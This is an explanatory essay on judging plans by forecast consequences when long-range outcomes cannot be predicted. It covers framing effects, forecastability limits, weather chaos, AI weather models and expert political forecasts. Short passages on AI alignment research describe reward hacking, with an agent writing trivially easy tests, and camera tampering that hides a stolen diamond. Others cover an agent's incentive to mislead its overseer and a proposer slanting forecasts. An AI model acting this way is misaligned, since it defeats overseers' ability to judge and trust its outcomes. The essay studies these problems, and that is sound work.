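# Forecast horizons and framing: how plans are judged when their long-range consequences cannot be predicted

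## Judging plans by predicted consequences, and why distance in time matters

Consequence-based evaluation judges plans by what they would bring about. It separates three roles. A proposer, which may be a person, an organisation or an AI system, puts a plan forward and gains if it goes ahead. A world model, independent of the proposer, predicts what would happen if someone carried the plan out. A judge scores the predicted outcomes, and either never sees the proposer's description of the plan or gives it little weight. Governments do something close to this when they order an independent traffic forecast before approving a road. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, also favour the idea because they expect AI systems to propose plans that no human can follow step by step.

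Suppose a city has money for one transport scheme, and one team wants a tram line while another wants bus lanes. Both teams have written brochures, but the judge doesn't read them or learn which scheme is which. The judge sees only the predicted results of each plan after five years. Under Plan 1, the average journey to work takes 31 minutes, 14 people a year die on the roads and the city owes an extra 400 million. Under Plan 2, the figures are 34 minutes, 11 deaths and 150 million. The choice may still be hard, since the judge has to weigh minutes against lives and money, but neither team can sway it with persuasive language such as "world-class".

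For a forecast forty years ahead, the same sheet would show an average journey of between 20 and 60 minutes under either plan. Road deaths would depend mostly on what people are driving by then, if they still drive. The two columns look alike, but the judge must still pick one. If the brochures are within reach, the judge may well open them and let the proposers' wording influence the decision again.

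### The idea in AI alignment

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the method through an imaginary building called the SmartVault, in which an AI system operates a large array of locks, sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. A learned predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record afterwards. Many of the action sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, but people can still look at the predicted footage and say whether they like it. A second model learns to predict those verdicts, and a search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted results score well. Christiano and colleagues note that Everitt and colleagues had already named this method "current RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function.

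"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" deals mostly with a flaw in this scheme. A sequence of actions might tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine while the diamond is gone. This problem comes from hidden facts and would arise even if the footage came from five minutes ahead. An appendix takes up the separate problem of distance in time. It argues that to judge a very long-term future, a person would need facts and concepts that people do not yet have. Under its proposal, a person therefore judges only what would happen to them over the next 24 hours and whom they would trust to judge next, which by default is themselves a day later. That later self does the same, and so on down a long chain, until some distant delegate understands enough to judge the far future. The appendix adds that an AI system probably would not predict in any detail what those distant people will think.

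Training an AI system raises the same difficulty in practice. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Nobody can wait forty years to see a result before giving the reward, so the reward has to be based on someone's prediction. One variant, hindsight simulation, shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method in which the reward at each step depends only on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, not on what the action turns out to cause.

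Farquhar and colleagues wanted to stop reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high reward although the designer would not want it. In one of their tests, an agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write trivially easy tests. Under MONA it did not, because the reward for passing the tests later no longer reinforced writing easy ones. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer *think* an action will turn out well. They say the agent could be allowed to explain its action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely. That risk is a good argument for withholding descriptions.

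Separating the roles also makes errors easier to trace. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls the world model descriptive and the planner, which picks actions to meet an objective, normative. If one system does both jobs, an engineer who sees a bad plan cannot easily tell whether the prediction or the objective was wrong. Similarly, a proposer who also supplies the forecast can slant it in the plan's favor, and the judge will have trouble telling a prediction error from a deliberate slant.

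### What framing is, and how much of it the method removes

A framing effect is a change in judgement that follows a change in how the same facts are described. The standard demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which reports university students' answers to short questionnaires. One problem concerned a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. In the first, 400 people would die for certain, and in the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

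Tversky and Kahneman attribute the swing to the reference point, the neutral position from which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss. People tend to avoid gambles when they see gains and accept them when they see losses. The same outcome looks like a gain when described as 200 people saved and like a loss when described as 400 deaths.

The wording of the *outcomes* differed between the two groups. The programmes were identified only by letters, so the students saw only consequences, as a judge would under consequence-based evaluation, and the wording still shifted their choices by 50 percentage points. Showing a judge only consequences therefore leaves framing in place but moves control of the wording from the proposer to whoever writes the outcome sheet. If one world model describes the outcomes of both plans in the same format, neither the tram team nor the bus team gains an advantage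 from the phrasing, though the format may still tilt the judge towards caution or towards gambling.

How choices are laid out can matter as much as how they are worded. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, picked by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, picked by 3%, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When a different group of 86 people were shown the combined odds and amounts, all of them chose the better option. Someone who approves plans one at a time could make the same mistake even with perfect forecasts.

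In all these problems, the students only had to react to probabilities given in the question. Forecasts of distant consequences seldom come with such probabilities.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in the disease problem and roulette. Under *ambiguity*, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. The usual example is drawing a ball from an urn that holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. The ball will be red or black, but the probability of each color is unknown.

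*Deep uncertainty* goes further. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page on the American research institute's work on long-range policy, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities to use in that model, or how to value the results. The forty-year transport sheet can fail on all three counts. Planners may disagree about whether trams draw people into a city or follow them there. They may have no basis for estimating the probability that most people will work from home. Residents may disagree about how to weigh a quiet street against a short journey.

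RAND objects to "predict-then-act" methods, which require a prediction of the future before anyone can act. It argues that they make experts overconfident and shut other people out of the conversation. RAND's researchers prefer to look for plans that would work tolerably well across many possible futures. Judging plans by their predicted consequences is almost purely a predict-then-act method, so the objection applies strongly to it at long range. The objection is much weaker at five years, when forecasters can come close to knowing the probabilities of different outcomes.

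### How much of the future a forecaster can know

A horizon is the time between a forecast and the event. One can measure how much anybody could know at a given horizon before building any model, with a quantity from information theory. Write Y for the outcome h steps from now and I for all the information available today. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty of someone who knows only the base rate, that is, how often each outcome occurs in general. The conditional entropy H(Y | I) measures the uncertainty that remains for someone who makes perfect use of today's information. Forecastability is the gap between them, which mathematicians call the mutual information of Y and I:

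F(h) = H(Y) − H(Y | I)

Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, credits the climate scientist Timothy DelSole with showing that F(h) is exactly the largest average improvement on the base rate that any forecaster can achieve, when forecasts are scored by logarithmic loss. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Greater intelligence, from a bigger model or more computing power, can bring a forecaster closer to that limit, but only more information can raise it. An AI world model may well have more information than a human planner, and therefore a higher limit.

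The simplest worked case is a first-order autoregressive process, a series in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh random noise:

Y(t) = φ · Y(t−1) + noise

With normally distributed noise, the share of the variance in Y that today's value explains h steps ahead is φ^(2h), and forecastability is

F(h) = −½ log(1 − φ^(2h))

When φ is 0.95, the series is strongly persistent, and today's value mostly carries over to tomorrow. Forecastability is 1.16 nats at one step (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms), 0.22 at ten steps and 0.02 at thirty. The best possible forecast explains 90% of the variance at one step, 36% at ten and about 5% at thirty. When φ is 0.3, the series is weakly persistent, and forecastability is only 0.047 nats at one step and 0.004 at two. (In Catt's text, the persistent series stays above 0.5 nats through step ten, which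 does not follow from the formula.) A standard inequality implies that, at thirty steps, the probability a perfect forecaster gives to any event is on average within about 11 percentage points of the base rate.

Forecastability need not decline smoothly. Catt also analyzes a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, using only the current month's value. Forecastability falls from 0.14 nats at one month to almost nothing at six, then rises to about half a nat at twelve, when the season returns. The phrase "forecast horizon" can therefore mislead if it suggests a single cutoff. In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), Catt suggests listing the horizons at which a forecast can beat the base rate by a worthwhile margin, and that list may have gaps. These results depend on a stable process. If the rules of the system change, as they tend to do in cities over forty years, both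 the forecast and the earlier estimate of forecastability may be wrong.

A judge also cannot safely infer long-range skill from short-range accuracy. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduces an AI world model called LeWorldModel on a simulated task called TwoRoom, and compares three versions whose one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions planned better. For distant goals, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions under one published limit on the number of steps, although one of them matched random actions under another published limit. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst long-range planner of the three. The evidence is thin because it covers only three versions on one task. The versions also differed in how much context they used, which might explain the result.

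The discussion so far concerns a single outcome, but a judge needs the predicted *difference* between plans. Suppose journey times in 2066 depend on a common factor, such as the size of the city, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and on an effect specific to each plan, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. Suppose also that the world model forecasts the common factor perfectly and the plan-specific effects not at all. It then explains 99% of the variance under either plan, and forecastability is 2.3 nats, twice that of the persistent series at one step. But the forecastability of the difference is zero, so the sheet is useless for choosing between the plans.

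Plans can sometimes be compared even when future events cannot be predicted. Nobody can say in which year of the 2060s a river will flood, but a higher flood wall will hold back more water than a lower one whenever the flood comes. Uncertainty common to both plans cancels out in the comparison. A long horizon therefore prevents evaluation by consequences only when the plans' own effects can no longer be separated from everything else that happens. Because the city builds only one of the walls, nobody can observe the difference between them directly. This makes a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if someone takes a particular action, much harder to check than an ordinary one.

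### A judge with two cues

We can express this worry in a small model. Let d be the true difference in value between Plan 1 and Plan 2, positive if Plan 1 is better. Before seeing any evidence, the judge favours neither plan and believes that d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and precision 1. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a more precise cue has less noise.) The judge then receives two cues, each equal to d plus independent noise. The first is the forecast, with a precision of 4 at short range and 0.04 at long range. The second is the impression left by the proposers' descriptions, with a precision of 0.25 at both ranges, because a description of 2066 is no harder to write than one of 2031. These numbers are illustrative.

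By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of d is an average of the cues and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision divided by the total precision.

| | Short range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the forecast | 4 / 5.25 = 0.76 | 0.04 / 1.29 = 0.03 |
| Weight on the description | 0.25 / 5.25 = 0.05 | 0.25 / 1.29 = 0.19 |
| Weight on the prior | 1 / 5.25 = 0.19 | 1 / 1.29 = 0.78 |
| Correct choices, forecast alone | 85.2% | 56.3% |
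| Correct choices, forecast plus honest description | 85.6% | 65.7% |

Most of the weight the forecast loses goes to the prior. But the prior doesn't favor any of the plans, so at long range the way they are described usually determines which one is judged best.

Relying more on a plan's description at long range is not irrational, because the description is the best cue left, even though it has become no more reliable. If the description is honest, withholding it as a precaution lowers a judge's accuracy by more than nine percentage points at long range and by almost nothing at short range. Catt proves more generally that discarding information can never raise forecastability.

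Suppose the proposer of Plan 1 can write whatever description most helps the plan, and the forecast goes against Plan 1 by a typical amount, one standard deviation. At short range, the description would have to leave an impression of about +18 to overturn that forecast, which no judge would believe, because honest impressions have a standard deviation of 2.2. At long range, an impression of +0.8 is enough. That is well inside the range of honest descriptions, so ordinary enthusiasm can produce it. A judge who anticipates this can set the description's precision to zero, in effect ignoring it, but accuracy then returns to 56.3%, not far from a coin toss. The model doesn't predict how real judges behave. They may adjust the weights as Bayes' rule prescribes, fail to notice that the forecast has become less reliable, or give the description far too much weight.

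A proposer who can forecast better than the judge can also exploit that advantage without persuasive wording. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone watching a ten-second advertisement, skilfully chosen by a marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. The viewer had no strong preference among the available advertisements because their distant effects looked like noise. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and starts making them. Even an honest answer from the predictor might not have helped, since the kind of question-answering they have in mind cannot distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons the judge does not understand. Their tentative defence is to compare all the advertisements that had looked equally good and notice that only this one leads to paperclips.

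That defence needs a world model roughly as good as the marketer's. But the attack is also limited, because if nobody can forecast an advertisement's effect five years out, the marketer cannot design it to have a chosen effect then. A proposer can still benefit from describing a future that nobody can predict.

### When the forecast leaves plans unranked

The two-cue judge had a single probability distribution, however wide. Under ambiguity, the world model may justifiably return a *set* of distributions, which may not determine which plan has the higher expected value. Suppose the tram line is worth 10 if the city grows and −5 if it shrinks, while the bus lanes are worth 2 either way. If the chance of growth is p, the expected value of the tram is 15p − 5, which beats the bus lanes whenever p is above about 0.47. If a five-year forecast puts p between 0.5 and 0.7, the tram is better across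 the whole range. If a forty-year forecast puts p between 0.3 and 0.7, the tram's expected value could be anywhere from −0.5 to 5.5, so either plan could be better.

A natural rule for such cases is maximality. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that under this rule one option is preferred to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set, and any option that no other beats is permissible. Under this rule, neither the tram nor the bus lanes beat the other. With a dozen plans and a wide enough set of distributions, most of the plans may remain permissible.

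*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several stricter rules, which can lead to different choices. A judge who compares worst cases chooses the bus lanes, 2 against −0.5. One who compares best cases chooses the tram, 5.5 against 2. A judge who keeps every plan that comes out best under at least one distribution keeps both. A strict Bayesian would reject the set and insist on one probability, but the result then depends heavily on which one. At 0.5 the tram wins by 2.5 to 2, while at 0.45 the bus lanes win by 2 to 1.75, and the forecast gives no reason to prefer either probability. The judge therefore has to choose the rule or the probability on grounds other than predicted consequences.

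One well-known proposal is to keep the status quo by default. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley dropped the assumption that people can rank every pair of options and added the assumption, which he called inertia, that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer. In the journal version, *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, he acknowledges that nobody can predict a person's decision from such preferences, since the theory identifies only which options no other option dominates and which of those improve on the status quo.

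Inertia is a less safe default than it sounds for a judge who cannot see far ahead, because the same forecasts can lead to different decisions depending on which scheme the city regards as already under way. If the status quo is to build nothing, worth 0, the judge approves the bus lanes because they are better than nothing under every distribution, and rejects the tram because it is not. If the council adopted the tram in principle last year, so that the tram counts as the status quo, the judge keeps it because the bus lanes are not better than the tram under every distribution. A proposer can use publicity to influence which scheme the city treats as the status quo.

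## Weather: how chaos limits a forecast

Weather forecasters publish predictions every day and soon learn how accurate they were, so they know unusually well how far ahead they can forecast. Their base rate is climatology, the normal conditions for a place and date, usually averaged over 30 years. Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* defines a forecast as having skill only if it is more accurate than climatology.

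### How small errors grow

A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and moves it forward in small time steps. The estimate always contains errors, because instruments cannot measure everything. In a chaotic system, two states that start almost identical drift apart, and while the gap between them is small, it doubles at regular intervals. In his 1972 talk *Predictability*, which asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz estimated that small errors in large weather patterns double about every three days.

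Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 1 unit, the error doubles every three days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 16. That takes four doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. If better instruments halve the starting error, it lasts 15. With this kind of chaos, long forecasts need very precise starting measurements, but enough precision would make a forecast of any length possible. Lorenz's 1963 model, which has only three equations, behaves this way.

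In 1969 Lorenz reached a bleaker conclusion about fluids with motions of many sizes. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours, and errors in smaller eddies double even faster. Once these errors grow large enough, they disturb the bigger patterns around them. Lorenz thought that even if observers had measured the bigger patterns perfectly, appreciable errors would appear in them after a day or so and then grow as if they had been present from the start. Halving the errors at the scale of clouds would extend the forecast by only hours.

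Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, turns this into simple arithmetic. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each one as uniform. Suppose a model forecasts well for 7 days, and someone buys a computer that can halve the width of the boxes. The errors now come from smaller motions, which in Palmer's example grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

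7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Infinitely many halvings only double the range. The 7 and the ½ are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on how much energy the small motions have. Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones only if energy falls off towards small scales more slowly than the inverse cube of the wavenumber, which is higher for smaller motions. If energy falls off faster, there may be no limit. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that the exact equations of fluid flow have a finite limit.

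### Where the two weeks come from

The two-week figure is older than the 1969 argument. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in 14 days, and extrapolating from it gave a limit of roughly two weeks.

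Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with a much better model, the 9-kilometre model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses for its daily forecasts. They ran ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, for 20 days from three dates in winter and three in summer. After 10 to 12 days, the runs with realistic starting errors differed as much as randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. With errors a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. In one case, the main forecast missed a cold spell in northern Europe 15 days ahead. A run with a minute change to its starting state predicted slightly warm weather in Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States.

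The growth of the spread closely followed a simple equation:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the variance between the runs as a share of its maximum, α is the ordinary growth rate of large-scale errors, and β is the rate at which small-scale motions feed in new ones. Starting from ε = 0, the spread reaches half its maximum after

T = ln(2 + α/β) / (α + β)

This time is finite whenever β is above zero, so even a perfect starting state does not give an unlimited forecast. The table uses illustrative values of 0.45 per day for α, which makes ordinary wind errors double in about three days, and either 0.001 per day or zero for β.

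| Starting error | Days to half the maximum, β = 0.001 | Days to half the maximum, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's (ε = 0.01) | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| A tenth of today's | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| A hundredth of today's | 13.6 | 30.7 |
| None | 13.6 | No limit |

The first tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast limit by almost four days, and the second extends it by about two hours. Slides presented at an ECMWF event, which also define the limit as the time when spread reaches half its maximum, put the limit at 13 days, compared with 8.5 days with current starting errors. Other simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite put it at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

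All these figures come from models, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that theirs is optimistic, since a finer model would contain more small motions that amplify errors. The figures also apply to large pressure and wind patterns. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives limits of one to two days for rain at the scale of individual storm systems, and one to three days for the strength of a tropical cyclone that has reached its peak.

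### What AI weather models have added

AI weather models learn from about forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They have beaten the best physics-based models at ranges up to ten days (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*). They also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, so large ensembles take little computing time. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now rival physics-based ones in probabilistic forecasts out to about a month. AI models still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting states.

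Forecasts about two weeks ahead improve only slightly on climatology. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on land temperatures 10 to 15 days ahead. Only FuXi and ArchesWeather had a lower average error than climatology over that range, by 8.0% and 5.3% respectively. By day 15, FuXi's advantage was 3.0% and ArchesWeather had none. During extreme heat, all six beat climatology by a wide margin, although ECMWF's physics-based model caught more of the extremes.

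FuXi achieves its low error partly by blurring its forecasts. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, a model trained to minimise average error does best by forecasting something in between. Over most of the globe, FuXi's temperature forecasts at this range vary 25% to 75% less than real temperatures. A judge who saw only this smooth forecast could mistake uncertainty for a prediction of mild weather.

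### Skill at 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim argued in 2025 that the atmosphere is predictable for much longer than two weeks. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, then traced the error back through the network to find changes to the starting state that would reduce it. Repeating this process many times lowered the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill, a correlation of 0.6 between forecast and observed departures from normal, for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable until day 33.

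The result shows that suitable starting states exist, at least for GraphCast, but finding them required knowledge of the weather being forecast. Almost all of the 33 days lie inside the period used for fitting. When Vonich and Hakim fitted only the first 14 days, the forecasts stayed better than the unadjusted ones until about day 30. However, a starting state fitted this way already contains information about day 14, and day 24 is only ten days later. The fit is still not simple memorisation, because the number of adjustable values is just 1.6% of the number to be reproduced.

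Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, the four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

To use this in practice, forecasters would need to find the right adjustments before they could observe the later weather, and Vonich and Hakim have no method for that. When they added the average adjustment to every starting state, which a forecaster could do in advance, the error fell by only 1% to 2%. Yesterday's adjustment would not help much either, because the adjustments to wind and temperature change almost completely within a few days.

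The experiment is still relevant to the theory, because if small-scale errors always overwhelmed the large patterns within two weeks, no starting state should give a good forecast for a month. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the small scales may affect the large ones only weakly, which would mean a very small β in the equation above. However, GraphCast does not reproduce the rapid growth of small-scale errors, so its results are doubtful evidence on this point.

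### Models that miss the butterfly effect

Palmer describes a test by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who divided the usual starting errors by 1,000. The tiny errors grew very quickly at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the gap to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They first trained twelve networks of identical design on records of varying completeness from a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on complete records reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on the coarsest records. A network trained on coarse records learns the average effect of the small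 motions on the large ones, but not how the small motions amplify errors.

The four official Pangu-Weather models, trained to step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, show the same trade-off. As the step shrinks from 24 hours to 1, error growth becomes closer to what Lorenz described, and the skilful lead time falls from 9.3 days to 2.0. This comparison is less clear-cut because the one-hour model has to run 24 times to cover a day and can add a new error each time. It also generates more small-scale variation than the reanalysis contains. Results from the simplified atmosphere partly ease this concern, since shortening the step had little effect there when the fast variables were missing.

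The omission therefore helps in predicting next week's large weather patterns, but it could mislead a judge who needs to know how uncertain the forecast is. The judge estimates uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble. If the model does not amplify small differences, the runs stay close together and the future looks more certain than it is. In the table's example with a tenth of today's starting error, the true variance reaches half its maximum after 13.5 days. A model with β = 0 would put it at 4% of the maximum, so the range shown to the judge would be less than a third as wide as it should be. Two plans whose outcomes overlap could then look clearly different.

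With today's larger starting errors the problem almost disappears, because ordinary error growth is much larger than the contribution from small scales. This fits Chen and colleagues' tests of four AI ensemble models. For patterns thousands of kilometres across, the spread matched that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble within about 12 hours. At around 400 kilometres, one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth of the right spread and remained too low throughout. The tests used a single starting date and five-day forecasts, so results at longer range are less certain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing growth harms probability forecasts weeks to months ahead.

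### What survives past the limit

Lorenz pointed out that if a butterfly can cause a tornado, it can just as easily prevent one. He proposed that small disturbances change the order of weather events but not their frequency. Every plan disturbs the air and so rearranges the weather a month later. If Lorenz is right, someone judging plans can ignore this side effect, because it doesn't make storms more frequent under one plan than another.

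Averages can also be predicted further ahead than daily details. Lorenz thought that weekly temperature and rainfall might remain predictable after whole weather patterns no longer were. Beucler and colleagues explain that beyond about two weeks, skill increasingly comes from slow parts of the climate system, such as sea-surface temperature and sea ice. These shift the odds of a warm or wet season but do not determine the weather on any one day. As that information fades, a well-calibrated forecast should return to climatology.

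Some forecasts offer daily detail anyway. AccuWeather (2013) announced free forecasts for the next 45 days to help people plan events such as outdoor weddings, and extended the range to 90 days in 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *90-day forecast* gives the example of Memorial Day, at the end of May, with a forecast high of 73°F, a low of 64°F and 0.75 inches of rain. Official seasonal outlooks give only the probabilities of above- or below-normal temperature and rainfall for the whole period. A radio interviewer asked AccuWeather's founder, Joel Myers, whether the 90-day forecast was a best guess from historical data. He replied that all the company's forecasts were "based on the latest science" (KAXE, *AccuWeather Launches 90-Day Forecast To Help You Plan Ahead*, 2016).

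In independent tests, climatology often matched or beat long-range daily forecasts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Atmosphere's secrets safe* covered one 40-day stretch in one city, and climatology was closer than the forecast to the actual temperature on 18 of the last 27 days. The meteorologist Jon Nese had students at Penn State follow the 45-day forecasts for 15 cities over 93 days. Beyond about ten days, climatology did as well or better, according to *Students put AccuWeather long-range forecasts to the test*, republished by ZestSync. These tests predate today's AI models, but the results of Decancq and colleagues suggest that a daily temperature forecast weeks ahead would still add very little. A couple who moved their wedding because of the 0.75 inches would have had no good reason to expect better weather on the new date.

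### Equal plans and unknown plans

Suppose a town is choosing between 12 June and 19 June next year for an open-air concert, and decades of records show rain on 30% of days in both weeks. Nobody can predict which date will be dry, but the chance of rain is known and is the same for both. If the stage costs slightly less to hire on 12 June, that is therefore enough reason to choose it. A promoter's promise of sunshine on 19 June should not affect the decision. The same records could also be used to rank two dates if one were in a much wetter month.

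Suppose the town is choosing between two reservoir designs, one suited to a wetter climate and the other to a drier one, and climate models disagree about which climate is coming. Past weather cannot show which is right. Beucler and colleagues note that the historical record contains only one example of the climate's slow response to human influence, and that AI climate models that reproduced much of the recent past disagreed when tested with uniformly warmer seas. The judge therefore faces ambiguity, and in some cases deep uncertainty. One design may be far better than the other, so a slightly lower price is not enough reason to choose one.

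An outcome sheet that showed only a wide range for both options would make the concert and the reservoir look alike. A judge who treated the reservoir designs as equal would choose between them based on a minor consideration, or the wording of a brochure, even though the choice could matter a great deal. Past forecasts help distinguish the two situations. For the concert, the judge can check how often it rained on dates with a forecast 30% chance of rain, but nobody has a comparable record for a climate that has not yet occurred.

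## World politics: expert and AI forecasts from weeks to 25 years

Hardly anyone has scored 25-year forecasts of world politics, because doing so means waiting 25 years. The best available record comes from a large study of expert forecasts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Most of the forecasts looked one to five years ahead, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked some participants to forecast 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these long-range forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

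### Bombs and borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They judged how likely each of 21 countries, including Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and confirm it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Canada or a redrawn line between Russia and Ukraine. Tetlock and colleagues picked these topics because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters "a sporting chance". People spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero.

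The Brier score measures the error of such forecasts as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. When events are rare, 0.25 is easy to beat, so Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the score of a forecaster who gave every country the true base rate for the period. This benchmark is demanding because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that rate.

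| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

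At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the base rate. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters had given 52% and 13%. Across all three horizons, the specialists were wrong 23% of the time when they put the chance above 50%, against 45% for the others, so they were not simply predicting proliferation more often.

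Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters. Both groups beat the base-rate forecast by about a third at 5 and 10 years but by only about an eighth at 25. Error on borders grew 2.5 times as fast as error on nuclear weapons. The base-rate forecast's error rose by the same amount, 0.08, on both topics, so the faster growth on borders is not just because more borders changed as the years passed.

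Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in 2015 that nobody could predict geopolitics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The nuclear result is a reason to soften that claim, though it is hard to say by how much. The main statistical comparison covers 126 pairs of a candidate and a horizon, and ten of them count as a country going nuclear. The comparison treats these ten as separate cases, but they all come from India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested in 2006. However, the specialists kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three real cases as hard questions, and when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb. A note attached to one of the 1997 forecasts named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about, and put North Korea five to ten years away.

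Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts, such as whether a state already has a weapons programme and whether it believes its existence is under threat. These answers can stay the same for decades. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of border changes are less well understood. A 25-year forecast about nuclear weapons beat the base rate by a wider margin than a 5-year forecast about borders did, so the number of years ahead is a poor guide to whether a forecast deserves weight when judging a plan.

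### What forecasters draw on at long range

At 5 and 10 years, the best way to combine the study's forecasts was a method that assumes each person knows something the others do not. At 25 years, a plain average did slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at that range people differed mostly through random error, which averaging reduces.

Forecasters seem to have relied more on stories when predicting nuclear war. The 1997 group estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, and rated nuclear deterrence on a scale from extremely fragile to extremely robust. People who thought deterrence more robust thought nuclear use less likely, and the correlation strengthened from −0.55 at 10 years to −0.68 at 25, −0.72 at 50 and −0.77 at 100. This one general belief accounted for about 30% of the variation in the 10-year forecasts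 and about 59% in the 100-year ones. Nuclear specialists saw much less risk than the others at 10 years (5% against 13%), but the two groups converged on about 40% at 100 years.

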